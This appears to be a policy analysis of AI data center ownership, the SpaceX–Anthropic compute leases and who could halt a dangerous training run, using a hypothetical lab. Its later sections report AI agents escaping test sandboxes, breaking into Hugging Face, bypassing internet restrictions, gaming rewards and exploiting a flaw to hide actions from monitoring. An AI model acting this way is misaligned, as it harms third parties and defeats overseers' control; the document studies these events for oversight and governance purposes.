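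The pause on environmental permits lasted less than two months, and some construction permits still went through. After two advocacy groups noticed this in October, the agency shut down its electronic filing system to stop those permits. It resumed normal reviews in mid-November, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. One of the first permits afterwards went to SpaceX, for a planned $24 billion data center at its Starbase site. ERCOT is due to report its findings on December 10, and there has been no public announcement of an end to the pause on grid connections.

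Texas may soon pause data center projects again. Gina Hinojosa, who defeated Abbott in his bid for re-election and takes office on January 19, has promised to keep projects on hold until lawmakers write stricter rules, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

### New sites and running ones

The Texas pause doesn't seem to have affected the computers already running at Abilene, and the campus may even have grown during it. Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings by September, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around November 1, although Oracle hasn't confirmed this, according to Kern. Those two buildings probably already had the approvals they needed.

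Authorities have much more power over a site that isn't running yet. The developer has to wait until they approve a new connection or permit, so they can hold up the site without ever making a decision. To shut down a running site, someone has to issue an order and defend it against an appeal, and the site usually keeps operating until the order takes effect. Project Jupiter has no power and no permit, whereas Southaven ran for more than a year without the permits that the NAACP says it needed.

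A local government also has more to lose by closing a working data center than by rejecting a proposed one, because it would have to cut its budget instead of just giving up expected revenue. Oracle's representatives say that Abilene will collect about $30 million a year from its data center project, even after a tax break, and that the project will provide 1,000 long-term jobs, though the Texas Tribune put the number needed to run the campus at about 100.

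Regulators also tend not to reopen their own approvals. In March 2026 the Michigan Public Service Commission refused to reopen the Saline case, according to its *MPSC goes big on batteries* (2026). The commission can still change the rates that Green Chile pays, but it has no authority over the construction or location of data centers. An agency that issues air permits can regulate only air pollution. It could restrict how much fuel a plant burns, but a court would probably strike down a condition about which models the computers train.

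A pause on new sites harms a lab later, much as a refusal to sell it new chips would. The lab can look for a friendlier state, but finding one gets harder when several tighten their rules at once. Four of the eight US Stargate sites that OpenAI and its partners have named are in Texas and New Mexico, and the incoming governors of both states have promised a pause.

A running site is again at risk of being shut down when a permit or exemption expires. Even with five extra months, the first Southaven turbines would reach their limit between January and May 2027, but SpaceX has promised to remove the temporary turbines only by July. If the permanent plant isn't ready by then, Mississippi's regulator will have to either extend the exemption again, against the reasoning of a federal judge, or tell SpaceX to turn the turbines off.

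## What changes when a lab rents its data center to rivals?

When xAI trained Grok 2 on Oracle's computers, Oracle could have locked it out. SpaceX now runs the computers and can lock out the competitors that rent them. Anthropic has rented machines from SpaceX since May 2026, and Google and a smaller lab, Reflection AI, have signed up since. If a judge ordered the Southaven turbines shut down, Anthropic could lose access to computers along with SpaceX.

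### The deal of May 2026

On May 6 Anthropic announced that it would use all the computing capacity of the first Colossus building, which it put at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs. Ji reports in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* that the extra machines would let Anthropic relax the usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool.

SpaceX disclosed the price two weeks later, when it filed to sell shares. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with lower fees in May and June while SpaceX brought the machines online. At the full rate, the deal would cost Anthropic about $45 billion. By June it covered about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus and Colossus II.

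SpaceX had room for a tenant partly because Colossus 1 was awkward to use for its own Grok models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into signal delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link the building to its other data centers. Those problems matter most for training runs spread over several sites and much less for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. Anthropic wanted the capacity mainly for inference, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* (2026).

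### When could either side leave?

In its May filing, SpaceX told investors that either side could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The passage Willison (2026) quoted from the filing mentions no minimum period. On May 28, Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with a mutual 90-day notice period. "The short term was our request, not Anthropic's," he wrote, according to Cape Fear Advisors (2026). In its final prospectus of June 12, SpaceX added that neither side could give notice during the first three months.

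If the periods are counted from May 6, the prospectus would have let either side give notice in early August and leave around November 4. If Musk meant that the 90 days came after the 180, the basic lease ran to November 2 and the earliest exit was January 31, 2027. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* reconciles the two accounts by adding the three months to the 90 days to get about 180, which is probably what Musk meant. Where Musk and the prospectus differ, the prospectus is the better guide.

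Neither date mattered, because the companies had already changed the contract. Anthropic disclosed in its October 26 registration statement that it had signed and amended several agreements with SpaceX since May, and had agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029. The price would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December.

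The new agreements also lock both sides in for longer. The initial period in which neither side can cancel ends in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other, and cancelling after that takes 90 days' notice. Without exact days, the earliest exits can only be estimated as about April and June 2027.

The $120.5 billion is therefore a maximum. If either company gave notice on the first possible day, Anthropic would pay between $12 billion and $22 billion from December onward, less than a fifth of that amount.

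SpaceX may now be Anthropic's most expensive supplier. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay it about $37 billion a year. Its minimums with Google, Amazon and Microsoft average about $34 billion a year combined, though it may well spend more than that. SpaceX could leave on 90 days' notice, while the three clouds are mostly locked in.

### What happened in November

Nobody has reported a notice of cancellation from SpaceX or Anthropic. On November 8 the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued on the *All-In* podcast that if computing became scarce, SpaceX could use the exit clause to cancel and offer Anthropic a new contract at two or three times the price. Anthropic, he said, would have little choice but to accept. Musk replied that the clause works both ways, since SpaceX's income would fall if computing became plentiful and cheap, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026).

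Anthropic repeated the October terms in an amended filing on November 10. The next day an X account posted what it called a summary of a meeting in which Anthropic had told analysts that the SpaceX contract would not continue past mid-2027. Neither company confirmed this, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). IT之家's *马斯克回应 Anthropic“提前终止 SpaceX 算力租赁合作* (2026) reported that some users suspected Anthropic had only been answering a hypothetical question about what it would do if demand for AI fell. Musk said that SpaceX would be happy to take the capacity back, but that he expected the opposite.

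A week later, at the New York Times DealBook Summit on November 18, Musk said Anthropic had told him it would most likely want another 10 gigawatts from SpaceX, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres* (2026). That is almost six times the 1.7 gigawatts SpaceX reported for all its AI computers at the end of September. Musk had an obvious interest in making demand look strong, and Anthropic has not announced such an order.

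### Google and Reflection AI

Google signed a deal with SpaceX on June 5 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs and related equipment. Google, which owns far more computing capacity than most of its rivals, described the deal as bridge capacity for its Gemini Enterprise product, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* (2026).

The contract protected Google against late delivery. If SpaceX had not supplied all the GPUs by September 30, it had one more month to do so. After that, Google could end the contract immediately, or keep the GPUs it had received and pay proportionally less, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Lands Multi-Year Google Cloud Deal* (2026). There is no public sign that Google did either, and in late November Musk said Google wanted more capacity (Kowalski, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*, 2026).

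Reflection AI signed a smaller deal later in June, worth $6.3 billion in total, according to Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*.

| Customer | Full monthly price | Runs until | When either side can give 90 days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About $3.1 billion | 2029 | After January 2027 for one agreement, after March 2027 for the other |
| Google | $920 million | June 2029 | After December 31, 2026 |
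| Reflection AI | $150 million | 2029 | Similar exit clause, start date unclear |

Google pays about $8,400 a month for each GPU, more than twice the roughly $3,800 Anthropic paid under the June terms. Colossus contains several generations of chips, so the two customers may have different ones, and Google isn't necessarily getting a worse deal. But Google's agreement to pay that much makes Palihapitiya's prediction easier to believe.

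### If Anthropic's AI harms humanity

Musk has also said publicly that SpaceX may reclaim the computing if Anthropic's AI harms humanity. The reported contract terms include no such right, and SpaceX can't add one to a signed contract just by announcing it. But SpaceX didn't file the agreements with its prospectus, so the full text could contain something similar, and cloud contracts often let a provider suspend a customer for illegal or dangerous use.

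Unless the text does contain such a clause, SpaceX could end the deal before early 2027 only by showing that Anthropic had broken some other term. After that, it could give notice for any reason, including fear of Claude, a higher offer from Google or Musk's annoyance. So the statement mostly describes one motive for using a right that SpaceX will have anyway.

In practice, Musk rather than an independent party would decide what counts as harm, because he controls most of SpaceX's votes. His opinion of Anthropic has changed a good deal within a year. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) reports that in February 2026 he accused Claude of hating white and Asian people, heterosexuals and men, and called this "misanthropic and evil". By July he was promising not to sabotage the company, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026). Someone who regards a chatbot's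 alleged bias as evil could interpret "harms humanity" very broadly.

The 90-day notice period also makes canceling the contract a poor way to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. In that time, the model could do a lot of damage and Anthropic could copy it elsewhere. SpaceX's staff could instead lock Anthropic out on the first day, and a court might rule much later on whether the contract allowed it. Claude's users would notice immediately, but if Anthropic uses Colossus mainly for inference, a lockout would barely affect a training run on Amazon's or Google's machines.

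### Would SpaceX want the capacity back?

SpaceX argued in June that losing Anthropic would do little harm to its business. Securities and Exchange Commission staff had asked why it hadn't filed the agreements as exhibits, as a company must do with contracts its business substantially depends on. SpaceX replied that it could easily rent the capacity to other customers or use it for its own models, and that either side could end the agreements without penalty, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

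SpaceX wanted to keep the contracts out of its filing, so it had a reason to play down its dependence. But its later accounts show that a single customer provided 34.5 percent of its third-quarter revenue, about $5 billion, and Bloomberg reported that the customer was Anthropic. Evercore ISI analyst Kutgun Maral estimated that at the full price Anthropic would provide a quarter or more of SpaceX's expected revenue in early 2027, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?* (2026). SpaceX's lenders and the owners of its leased chips also want that rent to keep coming in.

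SpaceX has more reason to take back the machines in Colossus II than those in the first Colossus, which it had trouble using for Grok. It is training Grok-5 at Colossus II and has said that it wanted a short lease so that it could reclaim capacity if its own needs grew.

New construction would make that less likely. SpaceX planned to reach 2.5 to 3 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and Musk said he would be surprised by less than 13 gigawatts a year later. If it gets close to that, it will need tenants more than it needs its old machines back. But Deutsche Bank analysts have warned that its Texas projects could be late, and the state's incoming governor has promised to hold up new data centers. Palihapitiya's argument depends on this kind of delay. A pause meant to restrain the industry would make every running data center more valuable and strengthen SpaceX's position against the labs that rent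 from it.

### A rival compared with an ordinary cloud provider

Amazon, Google and Microsoft also compete with Anthropic, which warned investors that such providers could favor their own AI products in placement and integration, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. So cloud providers and rival labs differ only in how much they compete with Anthropic, though that difference is large.

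Amazon and Google invest in Anthropic and resell Claude, so they lose out when Anthropic does badly. SpaceX has no known stake in Anthropic, and Grok might win some of the customers that Claude lost. Amazon also rents computers to a great many businesses, many of which would worry if it threw out a large customer for competitive reasons. SpaceX has only three known AI tenants, so it has fewer customers to worry, but doing so would still be expensive because it needs more tenants to fill its planned sites and AI is now its largest business. The AI segment brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter, according to *SpaceX-Aktie vor Mega-Rally?*, or just over half of the company's revenue.

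Labs do cut off customers for competitive reasons. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of the direct access to its Claude models for Windsurf, which makes programming tools. It gave less than a week's notice, while OpenAI was reportedly buying Windsurf. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs are harder to replace than access to a model, so cutting off a tenant at Colossus would do far more harm.

A rival that runs the machines can also learn from how its customers use them. Amazon's cloud staff treat the number of chips a customer uses, and when it uses them, as billing information. A company planning the release of Grok-5 could use the same information to estimate how fast a competitor is growing and when its next model might appear. The contract leaves Google the owner of its models and data, but the company running the machines could still see these patterns. Google's Donald Harrison was also to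 sit on SpaceX's board, which could give one of Anthropic's rivals inside knowledge of the company that houses Anthropic's machines.

### The tenant's hold on its landlord

Renting to rivals gives SpaceX and its tenants power over each other. Once the first periods end, Anthropic can leave for any reason, without a court order. Judging by the third quarter, that would cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue. Few of SpaceX's lenders or suppliers could do as much damage unless SpaceX first broke a contract.

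Leaving Colossus now would hurt Anthropic badly, because it is short of computing and could not replace the machines within three months. It is trying to change that through a program called Anthropic Direct, in which it leases chips and places them in data centers that other companies run for it. As those sites open, Anthropic will be able to threaten to leave more credibly and will have less to fear if SpaceX threatens to evict it. It could in principle use that position to ask how SpaceX trains Grok, though it has shown no sign of doing so.

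### Where the leverage went

No cloud company can switch off Grok's training at Colossus, but when SpaceX began renting machines to Anthropic and Google, it gained the ability to shut down their work on those machines. If more labs build data centers and rent out spare capacity, power to stop each lab's work will shift from cloud companies to competitors.

This would also complicate the plan to use cloud providers as a checkpoint. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, SpaceX would have to police Anthropic and Google, while its own training of Grok on the neighboring machines might escape the rules. SpaceX has little reason to help Anthropic hide anything, the danger Heim and colleagues saw in close partnerships. But it does have a reason to raise a false alarm, so a government would have to independently verify any warning from SpaceX about Claude.

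## Could any of these parties stop a dangerous training run?

SpaceX can lock Anthropic out of Colossus, but no company can do the same to SpaceX. A hypothetical example shows what difference that would make if a lab began a dangerous training run.

Marlow, the invented lab from earlier, has recovered from its money troubles and built its own data center. It owns the building and runs the computers, but it leases the land, and it leases a third of its chips from Tern. A bank lent it money for the building. It buys half its electricity from the local utility and makes the rest with gas turbines, for which it has an air permit.

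On day 1 Marlow starts a 90-day training run. Outside experts think the finished model will be able to hack into hospitals and power grids without human help, and they warn all of Marlow's suppliers that morning. (Real suppliers would probably learn of the danger much later, if at all.) Marlow thinks the experts are wrong. It pays every bill, and no law forbids the run.

### When the lab owns its site

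The run itself gives these outsiders no right to act. A determined outsider could still look for an unrelated breach, so the third column shows how fast each could act if it found a breach on day 1. The last row is for a version of the case in which Marlow rents its computers.

| Outsider | Does the run give it a trigger? | Effect on the run if it finds another breach | What acting would cost it |
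|---|---|---|---|
| Landowner | No | Can sue around day 33; a ruling by day 90 is unlikely | Rent from a reliable tenant |
| Bank | No | Can demand repayment within weeks; no effect if Marlow borrows elsewhere | Interest from a reliable borrower |
| Tern, which owns a third of the chips | No | Might collect its chips by day 60, so the run ends around day 105 | Rent worth more than used chips |
| Chip maker | No | Can stop repairs; about 1 percent of the chips fail by day 90 | Little this year, a large customer later |
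| Utility | No | Can cut half the power around day 30, so the run ends around day 150 | Lost sales and trouble with its regulator |
| Permit authority | Only if the turbines break air rules | Probably none before day 90 | Tax income and a legal fight |
| Cloud provider | Perhaps | Can stop the run within minutes | A very large customer, and perhaps the value of its own shares in the lab |

The lease lets Marlow operate a data center, so to claim a breach the landowner would have to stretch a general term, such as the usual ban on causing a nuisance. If Marlow has 30 days to fix a breach and the law requires another three days' notice, as in Ohio, the landowner could sue on about day 33. The court would have 57 days left to decide a case that Marlow would fight hard.

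The bank has a better chance of finding a breach, because a borrower can pay on time and still break a covenant, as SpaceX did when it bought xAI. New York courts generally let a lender enforce a clear written right whatever its motive. If Marlow broke a covenant, its bank could therefore demand repayment on that ground, even if its real reason was fear of the model. The run would continue if Marlow found another lender.

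Tern would need a court order to remove its chips, because Marlow controls the building. If Tern got one unusually fast and removed the chips on day 60, the last 30 days of training would take about 45 days on the remaining two-thirds of the machines, provided Marlow's engineers could divide the job among fewer chips.

Nvidia, or whoever made the chips, could refuse to repair them. If 5 percent of the chips fail for good each year, Marlow would lose a little over 1 percent of them during the run. The chipmaker could also refuse to sell Marlow the next generation of chips, which would hurt its next run.

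Of these parties' notice periods, the utility's fits most easily within the 90-day run. If its contract had the same cure periods as DTE Electric's in Michigan, it could suspend service about 30 days after notifying Marlow of a breach, or 60 days if the breach took longer to fix. If it cut power on day 30, Marlow could continue on its turbines at half power, and the remaining 60 days of training would take about 120. A lab without turbines would have to stop. But the utility would probably never get to cut the power, because a lab with money can fix most breaches within the cure period.

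Trying to shut off the turbines would take longer. After more than seven months, the NAACP's lawsuit had not forced SpaceX to turn off any of its turbines in Southaven, and Marlow already has the kind of permit at issue in that case.

In this case, these outsiders pose a greater risk to a lab that trains a harmless model but neglects its paperwork than to a lab that trains a dangerous model with its paperwork in order.

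### When the lab rents its computers

Now suppose Marlow rents everything from a cloud provider on terms like those AWS publishes. The provider may suspend Marlow if it reasonably believes Marlow's use is a security risk to a third party. Training a model that can break into hospitals could qualify, though Marlow would argue that a half-trained model with no internet access hasn't put anyone at risk yet. A lab of Marlow's size might also have negotiated a narrower clause.

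The provider could disable the account within minutes, but deciding to do so would take longer. It could infer from its billing records that a training run was under way, but not what the model was learning. It would have to rely on the experts' warning and whatever Marlow chose to tell it, and then risk a contract worth billions on its own judgment of a scientific dispute.

A cut-off would also prevent less if it came later. If the provider cut Marlow off on day 10 and Marlow needed two months to set up elsewhere, the run would end around day 150. The utility could cause the same delay, but only after a breach that Marlow failed to fix. If the provider waited until day 80, Marlow would already have done eight-ninths of the training. With a copy of its latest checkpoint at another site, it would have something close to the finished model.

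### Who decided on the pauses of 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some training in 2026 after their models got into other organizations' computer systems. These are the best real cases for checking whether suppliers, lenders or landlords act when something goes wrong.

OpenAI's pause came first. In July, its agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response as a series of its own decisions. OpenAI immediately paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters for runs that could execute code or reach the internet through tools. For two weeks, it stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and earns rewards for doing them well, on its latest models intended for release. It also held back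 its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It restarted that run on August 28, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

On September 20 another agent got around the internet restrictions in a training run and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on October 1, 11 days after the pause began.

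Anthropic's incidents happened in tests run by other organizations. The company says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments. It told Axios that it wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off systems in which models run (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

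Anthropic had also interrupted its own work before any of this became public. In February it threw away three days of training on its Mythos Preview model, which had learned to game its rewards, and resumed from an earlier checkpoint. In April it stopped changing its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10 percent of them.

In these accounts, neither company mentions a supplier, lender or landlord taking part in the decisions. Microsoft or Amazon could still have raised concerns privately, which neither side would have much reason to publicize. The US government seems to have been told about decisions rather than to have ordered them. When OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model in August, a White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed" the administration, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*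 (2026).

Some outsiders did influence events by supplying information. Anthropic started looking for incidents of its own because OpenAI had disclosed one. Five days after Anthropic reported what it found, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's own test. Although the institute had no lease or loan to enforce, Anthropic changed how outside testers may use its models.

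The labs could also act much faster than anyone in the table except the cloud provider. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

The Hugging Face attack came closer than Marlow's run to meeting the standard cloud terms for suspension, since a third party had already suffered a break-in. There is no public sign that any cloud provider suspended OpenAI. But OpenAI had already stopped much of the work itself, so a suspension would have added little.

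The suppliers' contracts may even have made it harder to pause training. Anthropic's computing and infrastructure commitments total about $190 million a day over the year after September 2026, and it owes most of that whether or not the machines are training. It could use idle machines to serve customers, so a pause would cost it less than the full amount, but it would still lose money each day.

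These cases are weak evidence of how a lab like Marlow would behave, because OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to stop. They could also have chosen to continue. Anthropic once promised to pause training if its models outgrew its ability to control them, but it rolled that promise back in February 2026, according to Axios. A voluntary pause also doesn't guarantee that the lab fixes the problem. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades OpenAI made after the first incident had proved insufficient.

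### Did owning the site remove a real safeguard?

The table gives some reason to worry about lab-owned data centers. Only the cloud provider combines a contract term that might cover a dangerous run, staff who can see that a run is under way, and the ability to shut it off. The utility can cut the power but has no suitable contract term. The landowner and the bank have no suitable term and no way to shut off the run. A lab that builds its own site takes over the cloud provider's role, the only one from which another company could have intervened in time.

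A counterargument is that cloud providers have never publicly used their power to suspend accounts against a frontier lab, so labs that build their own data centers are escaping a mostly theoretical constraint. Events in the summer of 2026 support this. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, which is about as clear a security risk to third parties as a cloud provider is likely to see, yet it apparently kept all its cloud accounts.

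But a power that nobody uses can still affect behavior. OpenAI's staff knew that their cloud providers could suspend them, and that may have been one more reason to act quickly and tell people, though outsiders can't check this. Lawmakers could also have required providers to cut off certain customers, as Egan and Heim proposed. Such a rule, which no government has tried, would not reach a lab that owns its site.

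Cloud providers probably never used their power to stop a training run, so how much its loss matters depends on whether they would ever have used it. The loss is small if they were always going to side with their biggest customers, but considerably larger if Congress might one day have ordered them to act.

### Finding a site and being allowed to stop it

Some people think lab-owned sites could help governments keep track of labs, because a gigawatt campus stays in one place, while a lab that rents from five clouds in ten states is hard to follow. An inspector would know where to find Marlow, for example. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026), which is public and uses Epoch AI's data, shows 96 of the largest AI sites, 76 of them running. In 2025, environmental lawyers counted xAI's turbines in Memphis from aerial photographs.

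The inspector would lack a reason to go in. Governments have mostly used their new powers on data centers that don't exist yet, and Marlow's is already running. New York has a one-year moratorium on building new data centers, at least 100 towns and cities have banned them, and 16 more states are considering restrictions, according to LB.ua's *Дональд Трамп пригрозив запровадити величезний податок для компаній* (2026). President Trump has threatened a "huge tax" on companies that build their data centers abroad, so the federal government is more likely to encourage Marlow than to raid it.

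The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a developer to restrict, slow or shut down an AI system after certain events. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, these include a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction, getting unauthorized access to its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or causing at least 10 deaths.

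Marlow could probably avoid the bill as it stands. The bill covers companies that offer a system to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it, and a model in training has no users or revenue. It also applies only after an incident, while the experts are warning about something that hasn't happened yet. The developer would have to carry out any order itself, because officials wouldn't get access to its servers.

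A lab that refused would face fines of up to $20 million a day. If the order came on day 30 and Marlow ignored it until the run ended, it could owe about $1.2 billion, roughly what Anthropic agreed in May to pay SpaceX for one month of computing. A lab that expected its model to earn far more might choose to pay the fines and finish the run.

In *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (Reason, 2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, said the government was very unlikely to be able to use such a law quickly in an emergency. He also warned that companies might meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. His first objection has some merit for a model spreading across the internet, but less for a 90-day training run, because an order that took a week would still leave most of the training undone.

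The US government has already restricted access to some models without intervening at a data center. The bill's supporters noted that the Commerce Department had used export controls to limit access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Those controls covered who could use the finished models, but they suggest that a government with the right law can put pressure on a developer wherever the computers are and whoever owns them.

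Ownership would matter again if the developer refused to obey. With a rented cluster, officials could give the same order to the cloud provider, which has little reason to break the law for a customer. If the lab owned the site, they would have to send people there or turn to the utility. Under terms like DTE's, the utility could cut the power once a new law made the supply illegal, but Marlow's turbines would keep half of its chips running.

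### Safety conditions in loans and leases

A bank or landlord is free to write a safety condition into its contract. A loan to Marlow could require it to stop any training run within two days if an evaluator approved by both sides reports that the model has passed a stated danger level. The bank would then have grounds to act based on the danger itself, and the deadline would be short enough to make a difference.

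Banks have attached similar conditions to loans for other reasons. Since 2003 many have followed the Equator Principles, under which they lend to large projects only if the borrower promises to meet environmental and social standards. In a sustainability-linked loan, the interest rate depends on whether the borrower meets targets such as lower emissions, but it usually changes by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. On a $3.5 billion loan like the one behind Valor's chips, a change of 0.05 percentage points is $1.75 million a year, which is too little to delay a training run.

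A loan condition that let the bank demand early repayment would be a stronger threat, but the bank might not want to use it. The bank would have to declare a default against a customer that was paying on time, and banks often waive defaults even when money is at risk. The lab could also escape the condition by paying off the loan, as SpaceX did when it repaid xAI's secured notes early.

A bank could more easily hold back money it hasn't lent yet. Developers usually draw a construction loan in stages, so the contract could require a clean safety report before each payment. The bank could refuse a payment at little cost and without going to court. This wouldn't stop a run on machines Marlow already has, but Marlow would know that training a dangerous model could leave its second site half-built.

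The public parts of DTE's supply contract and Nvidia's Ohio guarantee contain no AI safety conditions, and SpaceX describes none in its bridge loan. Private contracts may contain some.

Musk says he has the right to reclaim computers from Anthropic, which is close to a safety clause, except that he would judge the harm himself. *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes the investor Gene Munster, who thought the wording mattered less than "who's running the provision". Marlow's loan would therefore need an evaluator that both sides had approved.

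Export controls are a more promising example because they can make a data center's owner answerable for what its customers do. In May 2025 the Commerce Department warned that a company might need a license to let a Chinese customer train a model on its computers if it knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (Mondaq, 2026), by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, explains how contract terms can protect companies that host GPUs from changes in these rules. An owner that could be punished for its tenant's model has a reason to ask about the model and reserve the right to stop the run. Owners face no equally clear risk over a lawful model made by an American lab, so they have little reason to use their bargaining power to get a safety clause.

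### Reports, auditors and insurers

Governments could require data center owners to report large training runs, as Egan and Heim suggested for cloud providers, but a lab that owns its data center would be reporting on itself. President Biden's 2023 order, since revoked, did part of this by requiring companies to report the location and total computing power of their large clusters.

A utility would be a more independent source. DTE tracks its Michigan customer's demand in half-hour blocks, and a utility could warn officials when a site's power use looked like a large training run. The utility couldn't tell a dangerous run from a harmless one, and it would see only part of the demand at a site with its own turbines, but officials would still get a list of places to ask about.

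OpenAI has proposed that California instead require developers to monitor frontier models for possible serious incidents during training and evaluation. This would add to SB 53, a 2025 law that makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents to the state. The requirement would cover Marlow's run even on its own computers, but Marlow would do the monitoring, and it already thinks the experts are wrong.

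Outside auditors could fill that gap. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organizations, ran a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems in 2026. They found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Cloud providers and banks couldn't have discovered that vulnerability from their records.

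The review also shows the limits of auditing. OpenAI told the auditors it had patched the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they said they hadn't verified the fixes. They did the review earlier in the year and published their findings on October 22, and a 90-day run could easily finish during a delay like that. Auditors need the lab's permission to get in, and they can't stop a run themselves. A loan condition would give their findings some force, and the auditors would give the bank the expertise it lacks.

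Insurance could work in a similar way. Loans usually require the borrower to insure its machines, and a bank could also require cover for harm done by the lab's models. Suppose Marlow's insurer read the experts' warning and cancelled that cover with 30 days' notice, and Marlow then had another 30 days to replace it. If it couldn't, it would be in default on day 60, and the bank could act without forming its own opinion about AI.

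But insurers have been moving away from this kind of risk. They have almost no past claims to use in pricing an AI disaster. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including AIG and WR Berkley, had asked US regulators to let them exclude AI claims from some policies. A month earlier, it reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using their investors' money to cover possible claims. If a lab insures itself, no insurer can cancel its policy, so a bank that wanted to rely on this trigger would have to require outside insurance, which the lab may be unable to buy.
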